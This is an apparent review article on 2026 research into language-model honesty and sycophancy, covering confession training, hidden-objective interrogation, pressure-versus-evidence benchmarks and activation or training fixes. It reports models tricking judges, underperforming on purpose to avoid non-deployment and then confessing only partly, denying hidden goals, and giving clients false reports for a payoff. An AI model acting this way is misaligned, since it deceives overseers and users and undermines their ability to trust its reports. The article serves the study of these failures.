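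*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the difficulty of solving a problem with that of confessing honestly to explain why a model might cheat on the problem but then admit it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. It earns more by cheating. A false confession might also trick the judge half the time, but the model can make an honest one convincing by pointing to the trick it used. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, honesty earns more.

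This argument is plausible for obvious cheating but weaker for subtle faults. Suppose a model knows about a bug that the judge can't understand. If the judge accepts an honest explanation only 40% of the time but accepts a false claim that the program works half the time, the model gets more reward on average from the false claim. The confession judge is also an evaluator, so Friedl and colleagues' theorems apply to it. Separating the rewards removes the conflict between honesty and other goals, but the judge still can't check everything.

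The failures so far look fairly innocent. OpenAI found that almost all the missing confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Barak and colleagues later found that after a newer round of training, the model was more likely in most tests to identify its misbehaviour and admit breaking an instruction.

Results on one test appeared to get worse. In that test, the model was told that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, it more often failed to confess fully. Most of these failures were borderline cases in which it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the threshold, which an overseer would particularly want to know.

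Confessions also do not reliably reveal why a model gave an answer. Barak and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect the influence of factors such as a hint or a bias from either the confession or the model's written reasoning. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession. They note that these tests weren't a good match for confessions, which are meant to report wrongdoing. But Yang and Yeung's criterion concerns this kind of influence, so a model could confess every broken rule without revealing that flattery had changed its answer.

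### Did the training make models more honest?

It is hard to tell from the confession results whether rewarding honest reports makes a model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in its faulty confessions then either. The training may therefore have made the confessions more thorough without correcting many lies. More thorough confessions are useful to an overseer, but they don't show that the method would work on a model that was deliberately hiding something.

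The counting experiment comes closer to a real test, because the model learned to cheat without being told to. But it had no comparison run that kept the main reward and removed the reward for confessions. The confessions might have become more accurate even without that reward, since a model that uses a trick more often could also get better at recognising it.

In a clearer test, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 hidden objectives, such as getting a user to reveal an email address, and told it to keep them secret. When questioned, it denied having them. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of these, the assistant gave a false answer and admitted it when asked. In the other half, it gave a true answer and confirmed it.

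The trained model admitted its hidden objectives almost every time, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100% of the details, depending on the task. This honesty carried over from simple factual questions to long tasks with instructions to conceal, though the theorems don't guarantee that it would extend this far. The training changed the model's reports, but the model still pursued the hidden objectives about as often as before.

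The deliberate mistakes were important. A later version of the experiment trained the model only on the honest follow-up answers, without first teaching it to give false answers, and this had almost no effect on the interrogations. GPT-4.1 had already answered those follow-up questions honestly every time, so the training had no dishonesty to correct. Developers who want honesty to spread probably need to find situations where the model would otherwise lie and train it to tell the truth there.

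It is still uncertain whether a separate channel adds anything. Wang and colleagues gave their dishonest models a marked block of text reserved for honest statements. The models told the same lies inside the block, and training them to use it worked no better than improving their honesty in ordinary conversation and then asking for an honest answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the channel more completely by putting an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers switch off while the model does its normal work. Training the adapter can't make the model worse at that work, whereas confession training changes the parameters that the model uses for everything. The adapter still has to learn honesty from examples that somebody can check.

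## Testing whether reports resist pressure and follow evidence

Rewarding honest reports doesn't guarantee an honest model, so developers have to test the trained model. Many tests measure how often a model changes its answers when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their classifications when asked "are you sure?".

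A single rate like this can mislead, because a model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score.

### The resist and update scores

Yang and Yeung use two scores. Resist is the share of cases in which the model's report under pressure matches the one it gave without pressure. Update is the share of cases in which its report after new evidence matches the answer that Bayes' rule supports. Resist compares the model's reports only with each other, so it can't show whether the unpressured report was honest.

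A model that never changes its answer scores 1 on resist and 0 on update, and one that gives in to every objection scores 0 and 1. More generally, if a question has two possible answers and a model changes its answer at the same rate f whatever the reason, it scores 1 − f on resist and about f on update, so the two scores add up to about 1. Only the excess over 1 shows that the model can distinguish evidence from pressure. In a test of 300 cases, Yang and Yeung's 7-billion-parameter model, without any treatment, scored 0.28 on resist and 0.88 on update, an excess of 0.16 out of a possible 1.

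Some tests count only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this on the grounds that a change from wrong to right is "not clearly an error". Such a change makes the model more accurate, but if the user only insisted, the model had no better reason to change than if the user had been wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change should be judged by the support available at the time, since the model has no access to the answer key. The resist score is consistent with this because it counts every change made under pressure.

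### The Bayesian-witness benchmark

Yang and Yeung's main benchmark separates evidence from pressure by stating how reliable each witness is. It has five steps.

1. A program chooses one of two hidden states, each equally likely. For example, the state might be which of two boxes contains a prize.
2. The model sees cues with stated reliabilities, such as a cue that points to the left box and is right 80% of the time. The program adds up the log-odds to get the correct probability.
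3. The model gives an answer, a confidence and any caveat, and the program records them before anyone applies pressure.
4. The program creates at least nine variants of the case. Some change only the style of the prompt or the user's prestige, some add insistence, and some reverse the cues. In others, the user contradicts the cues as a witness with a stated reliability.
5. The model reports again, and the program compares the new report with the recorded one and with the correct probability.

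Some variants differ only in the witness's stated reliability, so a model can't pass by always trusting users or always distrusting them.

Yang and Yeung ran the benchmark on two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 600 cases. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

| Variant | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Different style | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Different prestige | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pressure without evidence | 0.77 | 0.91 |
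| Cues reversed | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Cues reversed, plus pressure | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Expert witness agrees | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Expert witness disagrees | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Witness no better than chance disagrees | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The two models read the cues correctly in 98% and 92% of their first answers, and they changed their answers at the same rates when the cues were reversed. A model that read the reversed cues correctly every time would change its answers at exactly these rates, because it would keep only its wrong first answers, which already match the reversed cues.

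### Incentives or unweighed testimony?

Yang and Yeung interpret the pressure result as a specific response to incentives, since changes of style and prestige had no effect. These controls rule out the explanation that any change to the prompt alters the model's reports. But the model could also be treating any opposing claim as information, regardless of how good the source is.

The witness results support this alternative. A witness who is no better than chance gives the model no reason to change its answer, yet the 7B model changed it 54% of the time. The same model changed only 2% of its answers when an expert agreed with it, so the switching wasn't random. When an expert disagreed, the rate was only six points higher than with the chance-level witness. The smaller model changed its answer 92% of the time with either witness, so it seems to have ignored the stated reliability altogether.

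The 7B model's stated confidence supports the same conclusion. It was within about 0.02 of the correct probability after the cues were reversed, but off by 0.12 to 0.15 after any testimony. The error was largest when the expert agreed with the model and there was no opposing view to give in to. Poor weighing of testimony would explain this better than sycophancy. The evidence is limited, though, because the model's confidence was already off by 0.11 before anyone testified.

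Incentives may still explain part of the result. Insistence changed 77% of the 7B model's answers, 23 points more than the worthless 50% witness did and 17 more than the expert did. That difference might come from social pressure, or the model might take insistence as a sign that the user knows something. The benchmark doesn't reward the model for agreeing, so calling insistence an "incentive" is an interpretation of the wording. Either explanation is bad news for users, but the two suggest different remedies to developers, since a model that can't weigh a 50% witness needs to learn to evaluate evidence as well as resist pressure.

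The task is unusual because it states how reliable each source is, whereas a model normally has to judge this from the source's record or arguments. Yang and Yeung also wrote a version that gives a history instead, such as "correct on 8 of its last 10 calibration questions", which is closer to how people earn trust. Even in that version, the model reads a summary of the history and doesn't have to keep track of who was right.

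Yang and Yeung also tested three models on ordinary multiple-choice questions, as a check on the artificial setting. To measure updating, they chose questions the model had answered wrongly, supplied a reliable correction, and had the user push a different wrong answer. Without treatment, Qwen followed the correction 62% of the time, Mistral 57% and Llama 73%. About a third of the corrections were worked solutions, and the others were assertions from a source described as reliable. Mistral followed only 18% of the worked solutions. Mistral may have had trouble using a long argument, so a low update score doesn't always mean a model resists correction.

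### Comparing the user with someone else

*BASIL* compares how a model responds to a user's opinion with how it responds to the same opinion from a third party, so it doesn't need to state how reliable anyone is. Its questions, such as whether an action is moral or how a negotiation will end, have no agreed answer or leave out some of the facts. The table gives the average shift in log-odds toward the opinion when each model states its probability once.

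| Model | Shift when a third party holds the opinion | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

An extra shift of 0.62 would move a 50% probability to 65%, and one of 0.07 to about 52%. The comparison with a third party matters most for GPT-4o mini. Without it, the model's whole shift of about 0.40 would look like sycophancy, but most of that shift occurred regardless of whose opinion it was. The results also depend on how the researchers ask. When they asked Llama 3.2 1B five times instead of once, its extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

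*BASIL*'s second measure checks each model against its own probabilities. Suppose a model assigns an outcome a 50% chance, and assigns a piece of evidence an 80% chance if the outcome happens and a 40% chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the evidence should raise the outcome's probability to 67%. If the model's estimate rises to 85% instead, its error is 18 percentage points. This measure works without a known correct answer, but it doesn't penalize an absurd conclusion that follows from absurd assumptions.

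The measured error can also shrink when a model is sycophantic. If the model had said only 55%, and a user's opinion moved it to 65%, the error would shrink even though the model understood the evidence no better. In practice, sycophancy tended to increase the error of models that had moved too far on the evidence and reduce it for those that hadn't moved far enough. The target probability also leaves out the user's opinion, so if that opinion is useful evidence, the measure counts a justified change as an error.

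Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compare each prompt with its opposite. They add a sentence such as "It is probably the case" to one copy of a question and "It is probably not the case" to the other, then calculate

S = log₁₀ [(P(yes | nudged toward yes) + τ) / (P(yes | nudged toward no) + τ)],

where τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. If the model says yes to 60% of the questions after one nudge and 30% after the other, S is 0.30. The method needs neither correct answers nor a second model to judge the responses.

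They tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three datasets. On Reddit posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. On choices between two responses to a question, Mistral averaged 1.35, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average, 0.25. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero on debate questions, so on average it leaned away from the user.

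Mistral's score of 5.97 for one of the twelve wordings depends mostly on τ, because a score that high is possible only if the model almost never chose the first response after a nudge away from it. If τ were 0.001, the same behaviour would score about 3, and Mistral's average would fall to at most 1.1 if the wordings count equally.

The score also depends on which answer is used as the reference. If the reference is "yes", a model that says yes 95% of the time after one nudge and 90% after the other scores 0.02. If the reference is "no", the same responses score 0.30, because the model says no twice as often after the second nudge (10% versus 5%).

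The strongest wordings were commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A". A model could reasonably read this as an instruction to assume A, so some of the effect may not be sycophancy. Bhalla and Gligorić acknowledge that a model that ignored everything users said would score close to zero. They checked responsiveness to real evidence only for Claude Sonnet, using a prompt that made it consider the opposite suggestion.

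### Right answers abandoned and wrong answers corrected

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* uses four existing question sets to test whether models resist pressure and follow evidence. If a model's first answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. If its first answer is wrong, the model receives a passage supporting the correct answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own view. The table averages the results over the four sets.

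| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected after the same passage as the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

On average, Qwen3 gave in to pressure far less often than the Llama models and corrected itself only a little less often, so a model can resist pressure without losing an equal amount of responsiveness. The rates varied widely by subject, however. Qwen3 abandoned 3.9% of its right answers in arithmetic and 35.9% in fact-checking. In fact-checking, Llama 3.2 3B abandoned 96.8% of its right answers and corrected 86.8% of its wrong ones. A factual claim has few possible verdicts, so a model that switched whenever someone challenged it would correct many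 of its wrong answers.

The two rates also come from different questions. A model is probably less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones, which would make the wrong ones easier to change. The witness benchmark avoids this problem by varying the source's reliability within the same case.

All four models learned less from a passage when it was presented as the user's view than as a reference note. This is compatible with *BASIL*, where the user's opinion had more influence than a third party's, because a reference note sounds more authoritative than an unknown person's belief. Shapira and colleagues found the same order within a single study, with models following credible sources more often than users, and users more often than neutral third parties.

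### A stated payoff

Insistence is at most an indirect incentive, whereas *Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) states a payoff in the prompt. Four small models that can read images see a red circle on a scale from 0 to 20, and each reports a number to a client who can't see the circle. The client then moves to that number. The model's simulated payment is highest if the client ends up at the circle in one version, and exactly three units to one side of it in another.

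When the prompt gave the circle's position in words, three of the four models reported the best-paying false number in all 120 cases. They did so again when the prompt added that the client wanted the true position. Gemma 3 4B reported the best-paying number in only 19 cases.

When Qwen2.5-VL 3B had to read the position from an image, it reported the paid number in 87 of 120 cases. Of the other 33 reports, 20 were true and 13 were wrong in some other way, with some overshooting the paid number, so a report that differed from the paid number was not necessarily honest. The average shift toward the payoff was about the same as with text, so an evaluator looking only at averages would have missed the difference between image and text.

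In another version of this experiment, Hasani Balyani asked the model to write down its own reading of the image before reporting to the client. Qwen2.5-VL 3B wrote the correct position every time, then gave the client the paid false number in 117 of 120 cases. Because the correct reading and the false report are in the same response, an evaluator doesn't have to infer the model's belief from a separate neutral conversation.

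It is less clear that the payment itself moved the reports. When the prompt replaced the payoff with an unpaid goal (that the client should end up three units to one side), Qwen2.5-VL 3B hit the target in all 120 image cases, compared with 87 for the payoff. Gemma followed the unpaid goal in every text case. The models may have taken the payoff as a description of their task. Across five paraphrases of the payoff, the number of text cases in which Qwen2.5-VL 3B reported the paid number ranged from 7 to all 120. If the incentive had a stable value to the model, its effect should not depend so heavily on phrasing. Still, the reports followed something other than the circle's position, so they fail the invariance condition unless an evaluator counts the payoff as a legitimate instruction.

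### Tests on leading models

Yang and Yeung used models with three to eight billion parameters because they also needed to read and change the models' activations, and they say larger models remain untested. The scores require only prompts and answers, so an evaluator could run the same benchmark on a model whose internals are private.

Among the tests described here, only the one by Shapira and colleagues covers both halves of the criterion on leading models of 2026. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models were especially likely to adopt a suggested answer when it came from a lookup tool, but most were nearly as likely to adopt it when the user merely said the tool had returned it. A user who wants agreement could therefore get it by claiming to have evidence.

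The figures for the two Claude models pool helpful and harmful suggestions, but they still limit what the adoption rate for each kind could be. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so Sonnet 5's 98% adoption rate for credible sources means that it accepted at least 96% of their wrong answers. By the same reasoning, it accepted at least 56% of users' wrong answers. Opus 5 adopted 27% of suggestions from credible sources, so even if all of those were corrections, it rejected at least 46% of the corrections from these sources.

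The gap between credible sources and users was 20 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 6 for Opus 5, so Sonnet 5's responses depended more on who was speaking. However, Sonnet 5 also gave in to users far more often.

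## Making a model meet the criterion: changes to activations and training

A developer whose model gives in to pressure can change its activations while it answers, or retrain it. Either fix has to raise the resist score without lowering the update score. Yang and Yeung started with activations, using a method that relies on the answer the model would have given without pressure.

### Finding the activations that carry the answer

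They took pairs of cases in which Qwen2.5-7B gave opposite answers, such as "left box" and "right box". As the model was about to answer in the left-box case, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from the right-box case. If that layer carries the answer, the model should now say "right box", even though the cues in its prompt favour the left. Across the pairs, the model switched to the other case's answer 95% of the time. When the replacement came from a case with the same answer, only 3% of answers changed, so replacing activations caused little disruption in itself.

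The effect appeared abruptly at layer 24 of 28. Each layer's activation is a list of several thousand numbers, but replacing only 16 combinations of them reproduced most of the effect. Yang and Yeung call this small part of the activation a report coordinate.

They found similar coordinates for the caveat and the stated confidence. On their scale, changing the answer coordinate had an effect of 0.63 on the answer and 0.18 on the caveat. Changing the caveat coordinate had an effect of 0.87 on the caveat and 0.08 on the answer. Changing the confidence coordinate had an effect of only 0.05 on the stated confidence, so the method has little control over the part of a report that a proper scoring rule would score.

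### Copying from a neutral run

The full method runs the model twice.

1. Someone edits the prompt to remove the pressure and keep all the evidence.
2. The model processes the edited prompt, and a program records its activations in layers 24 to 27.
3. The model processes the original prompt, and the program replaces the activations in those layers with the recorded ones.
4. The model gives its answer.

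The table compares this method with the alternatives on the witness benchmark. "Excess" is again the sum of the two scores minus 1.

| Method | Resist | Update | Excess | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 300 |
| Steering at a single strength | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 40 |
| Training on resistance alone | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 125 |
| Two-pass method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 300 |
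| Two-pass method, 16 dimensions only | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 300 |
| One-pass version | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 50 |

The perfect resist score is less impressive than it looks because the method copies the neutral run's activations into the end of the network. A developer could get the same answers by removing the pressure from the prompt. The 16-dimension result is more informative because it shows that a small part of the activations accounts for most of the effect.

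The one-pass version is closer to deployable because it doesn't need an edited prompt. Yang and Yeung trained a small module to adjust the late activations during a single run. Training the module to produce the right answers worked better than training it to copy the neutral coordinate, which scored 0.48 on resist and 0.82 on update. The resist score of 0.73 comes from 50 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.84.

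When training rewarded only resistance to pressure, the model kept its answer under three kinds of pressure wording that were not in its training examples. It also kept its answer in 99% of the cases where new evidence should have changed it.

### Why one steering strength isn't enough

Steering adds the same direction to the activations in every conversation, multiplied by a strength α that the developer chooses. A simplified calculation shows the problem. Let m be the log-odds by which the model favours its first answer. Suppose insistence lowers this by s, good evidence lowers it by e, and steering raises it by α. To resist pressure and still follow evidence, the model needs

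m − s + α > 0 and m − e + α < 0,

so α must be between s − m and e − m.

If insistence moves the model more than evidence does, no strength works. For example, with m = 2, s = 3 and e = 2.5, resisting insistence requires a strength above 1, but updating on the evidence requires one below 0.5. If the evidence is stronger, at e = 4, any strength between 1 and 2 works for this question. But for a question where the model is less sure, with m = 0.5, the strength would have to be between 2.5 and 3.5, so no single strength works for both questions.

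*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* found a related obstacle in four small models. The average change in activations that pressure caused overlapped with the average change that evidence caused, with a cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Steering against the effect of pressure therefore also steers against the effect of evidence. When the researchers removed the overlap before steering, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without making the model yield more, up from 5.

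Adjusting the probabilities of the model's output words, instead of its activations, has a similar drawback. At full strength, the adjustment stopped Yang and Yeung's model from changing any answers under pressure, but it raised the error in the model's confidence after genuine evidence from 0.026 to 0.17.

### Results on ordinary questions

Yang and Yeung then applied the method to multiple-choice questions from SycophancyEval, the test collection that Sharma and colleagues built. They used 300 questions for each of three models.

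| Score | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist, no intervention | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Resist, two-pass method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Update, no intervention | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Update, two-pass method | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Update, 16 dimensions only | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

To check that the 16 dimensions weren't specific to the questions used to find them, Yang and Yeung found the dimensions using half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Resist was still between 0.79 and 0.95.

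As controls, copying activations from the neutral run of a different question gave resist scores of 0.33 to 0.38, and adding a random change of the same size gave 0.31 to 0.39. The method therefore depends on the content of the matching neutral run. But both controls did better than the untreated Mistral and Llama models, so part of the gain for those two came just from disrupting the pressured answer.

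The update scores matter more here, because copying the neutral run doesn't guarantee a good update score. The neutral run keeps the correction and omits the user's wrong suggestion, so the method can help only as much as the model uses corrections without that suggestion. When the correction was a worked solution, the method raised the update score from 0.63 to 0.91 for Qwen and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Llama. Mistral's score rose from 0.18 to 0.37, but that gain could plausibly be chance (p = 0.07).

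### What the certificate covers

Yang and Yeung describe the two-pass result as "a causal certificate and upper bound under a constructible reference", and say they aren't claiming a deployed solution. The certificate shows that if someone can write the neutral prompt, copying its late activations is enough to remove the effect of the pressure, but not that the model meets the criterion on its own.

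Writing the neutral prompt is easy when the pressure is a separate sentence, such as "I'm certain you're wrong". Yang and Yeung acknowledge that it is harder when the same words carry both pressure and evidence, or when the evidence is only implied. For example, "As the nurse on duty, I'm telling you he never had a fever" both applies pressure and gives evidence. An editor trying to remove the pressure may delete evidence too, or leave some of the pressure in. Before editing, she must also decide which influences count as evidence, which is the hardest part of defining the criterion.

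This affects how to interpret one of the robustness tests, in which the researchers replaced stated reliabilities with a source's record and, in some cases, added a label that contradicted the record. The method followed the record, with a resist score of 0.90 and an update score of 0.96, so it is unlikely to depend on particular words. But the researchers don't say whether an unreliable witness's statement stayed in the neutral prompt for these cases. If an editor removed it, the scores partly reflect the editor's sorting rather than the method's.

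The neutral reference also preserves any misreport the model makes without pressure, so the treated model's reports could be completely unaffected by pressure and still be dishonest.

The swaps show that the late activations are sufficient to change the answer, but other parts of the network might be too. To test the 16 dimensions further, Yang and Yeung split the copied change into the part inside those dimensions and an equally large part outside them. The inside part gave a resist score of 0.90, and the outside part gave 0.38. This is good evidence that these dimensions matter, though Yang and Yeung don't claim they are the only ones that would work.

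They tested only models with three to eight billion parameters, and the failure may look different in other models. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight models almost always stuck to settled facts under pressure. On difficult puzzles, they conceded in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. If a model gives in mainly when it doesn't know the answer, the answer it gives without pressure is often a guess, and restoring that guess barely improves accuracy.

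### Training a model to match its neutral answer

Training can build the neutral reference into the model, so that nobody has to edit prompts during use. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried this before Yang and Yeung's work. They first copied activations from a neutral prompt into a pressured one, at every layer but only while the model read the prompt. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single middle layer raised this only to 65%.

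They then trained models either to give the same answer with and without the suggestion, or to have similar activations in both cases. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, on models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a leading commercial model in 2025. This is the best evidence that using a neutral reference works beyond small models. But the sycophancy test included only wrong suggestions, so a model that had learned to ignore users' suggestions entirely would also have done well.

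In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied four versions of consistency training to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. On questions the models originally got wrong, the training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones.

Invariance partly requires this, though Gupta and colleagues consider it a fault. The user suggestions they used were bare statements such as "I believe the answer is B", which a model should ignore unless users are right often enough for their opinions to deserve some weight.

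Training always put the suggestion before the question. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. Users can put their opinions anywhere, so a model that resists them in only one place isn't invariant. Training also seems to have weakened, but not removed, the route by which suggestions reach the answer. Resetting a few attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) to their neutral values corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

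Consistency training can also reinforce a bad habit. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic conversations in which the user was always right and the model always agreed. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which reduced the sycophancy in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Several of these methods have the model select or revise its own answers and then learn from the result, which can strengthen a stable bad habit. The experiment doesn't test Yang and Yeung's method, but it is a good reason to check a model's neutral answers before training on them.

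### Rewarding resistance and responsiveness separately

A developer can instead reward both halves of the criterion. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tested this using pairs of better and worse answers. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained only to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, it abandoned right answers less often, by 33 percentage points, but it also accepted corrections less often, by about 50 points. On questions about obscure people and works, however, the same kind of training reduced yielding to pressure by 42 points and made the model slightly better at updating. Training on both goals together helped, but it still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

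*Pressure, What Pressure?* divides the reward into more parts. For each question, the researchers wrote two passages of evidence that supported opposite answers, and recorded the model's answer to each passage without pressure. They then added a user who always argued for the same side, and who claimed to be a student, an expert or a Nobel laureate. For factual questions, the reward was

R = αR_q + βR_c + γR_p + εR_pos − δR_g,

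where the Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose. A separate language model calculates most of the terms by judging whether one text implies or contradicts another.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
| R_p, pressure resistance | Rewards not contradicting the neutral answer to the same evidence |
| R_c, context fidelity | Rewards agreeing with that neutral answer |
| R_pos, position | Rewards taking the side of the evidence when the user argues against it |
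| R_g, generic agreement | Penalises hedging and repeating the user's opinion |
| R_q, correctness | Rewards matching the neutral answer where it can be verified |

The neutral answer changes with the evidence, so a model can't get the full reward by always keeping its original answer. Like Yang and Yeung's reference, it isn't guaranteed to be true, and the researchers call it an anchor rather than a truth label.

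After this training, five models adopted wrong suggestions in SycophancyEval about 16 or 17 percentage points less often. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, so it still adopted more than half of them. The training hadn't included questions of this form, which suggests that the models' resistance to wrong suggestions generalized to some extent.

It is harder to tell whether responsiveness improved. In the main results, the researchers treat a higher "context faithfulness" score as better, but in the appendix they interpret a high score as a lack of sensitivity to the evidence. When they checked the score on artificial answers, fully sycophantic answers also scored higher (0.75) than perfectly resistant ones (0.001). Another measure is defined as an average probability, which cannot be negative, but one of its reported values is −0.78. At least one of the definitions must differ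 from what the researchers calculated, and the claim that the method improves both halves needs a clearer test.

Baselines also differ greatly between papers. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B never gave in to "are you sure?" in this study, but it gave in 90% of the time when Yang and Yeung applied insistent pressure to questions from the same collection. Differences in wording and scoring probably explain much of this gap, so comparing the two methods by their published scores would be misleading.

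### Teaching a model to weigh a source

Yang and Yeung (2026) argue in *Resist, Update, Reject* that training should reward a model for rejecting a source that is no better than chance, as well as for holding its answer against bare insistence and changing it for a reliable source. In typical training pairs, the preferred response keeps the answer when a user merely insists and changes it when a source testifies. If none of these preferences depends on the source's reliability, the model gains nothing by tracking reliability.

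They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by varying the weight on the examples that reward updating.

| Weight on updating | Follows a reliable source | Rejects a useless source | Resists insistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67% | 52% | 16% |
| 0 | 0% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% | 31% |

Raising the weight made the model more likely to follow both kinds of source. The untrained model distinguished them better than any trained version did, so the training weakened an ability the model already had.

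Their remedy was to make the right answer depend on reliability. Suppose the model's first answer has a probability p of being right, and a source that is right with probability r contradicts it. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the first answer become

p(1 − r) / ((1 − p)r),

which is below 1 exactly when r is greater than p. The model should therefore switch only if the source is more reliable than its own answer. A source that is right 75% of the time should change an answer held at 70%, because the model's belief in that answer falls to 44%. It shouldn't change an answer held at 80%, because the belief falls only to 57%. The model can't learn this by memorising which reliabilities are high enough.

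Yang and Yeung used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Across three runs, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64% before training. It resisted bare insistence about 74% of the time, up from 16%.

The model switched at a higher reliability when its prior confidence was higher, as it should, but the increase was too small. When its confidence was about 60%, it switched at an average reliability of about 75%, which was higher than it should have been. When its confidence was about 90%, it switched at about 89%, which was about right.

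Several controls help explain the improvement. Training the model to imitate the correct responses, without showing it the worse ones, gave an accuracy of only 50% and no useful threshold. Imitation might do better with other training settings, but in this comparison the contrast between better and worse responses clearly helped. A different preference method reached 86%, so the result doesn't depend on one formula. Stating the rule in the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy to 72%. On Llama 3.1 8B, three runs of preference training scored 94%, 91% and 74%.

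The model's ability to use reliability information was limited. Accuracy was 81% when the prompt gave reliabilities as percentages instead of decimals, but 43% when the prompt used phrases such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". Accuracy was 66% for reliability values that hadn't appeared in training.

A more serious failure occurred when an independent audit gave a source's real reliability and the source then claimed a different one. The trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained model. Training had taught it to believe what a source says about its own reliability, so a user could push it toward a particular answer by claiming to be right 95% of the time. Yang and Yeung suggest adding conflicts between audits and claims to the training data, but they haven't tested this.

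Yang and Yeung's two papers don't independently support each other, because they share authors, a type of benchmark and a main model. Yang and Yeung also warn against treating the loss of updating after resistance-only training as a separate finding when it appears in a companion paper. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of either the two-pass method or the reliability training. Gupta and colleagues cite the work but test other methods. The nearest outside check is *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, which supports the claim that resistance often reduces responsiveness but tests neither of Yang and Yeung's remedies.
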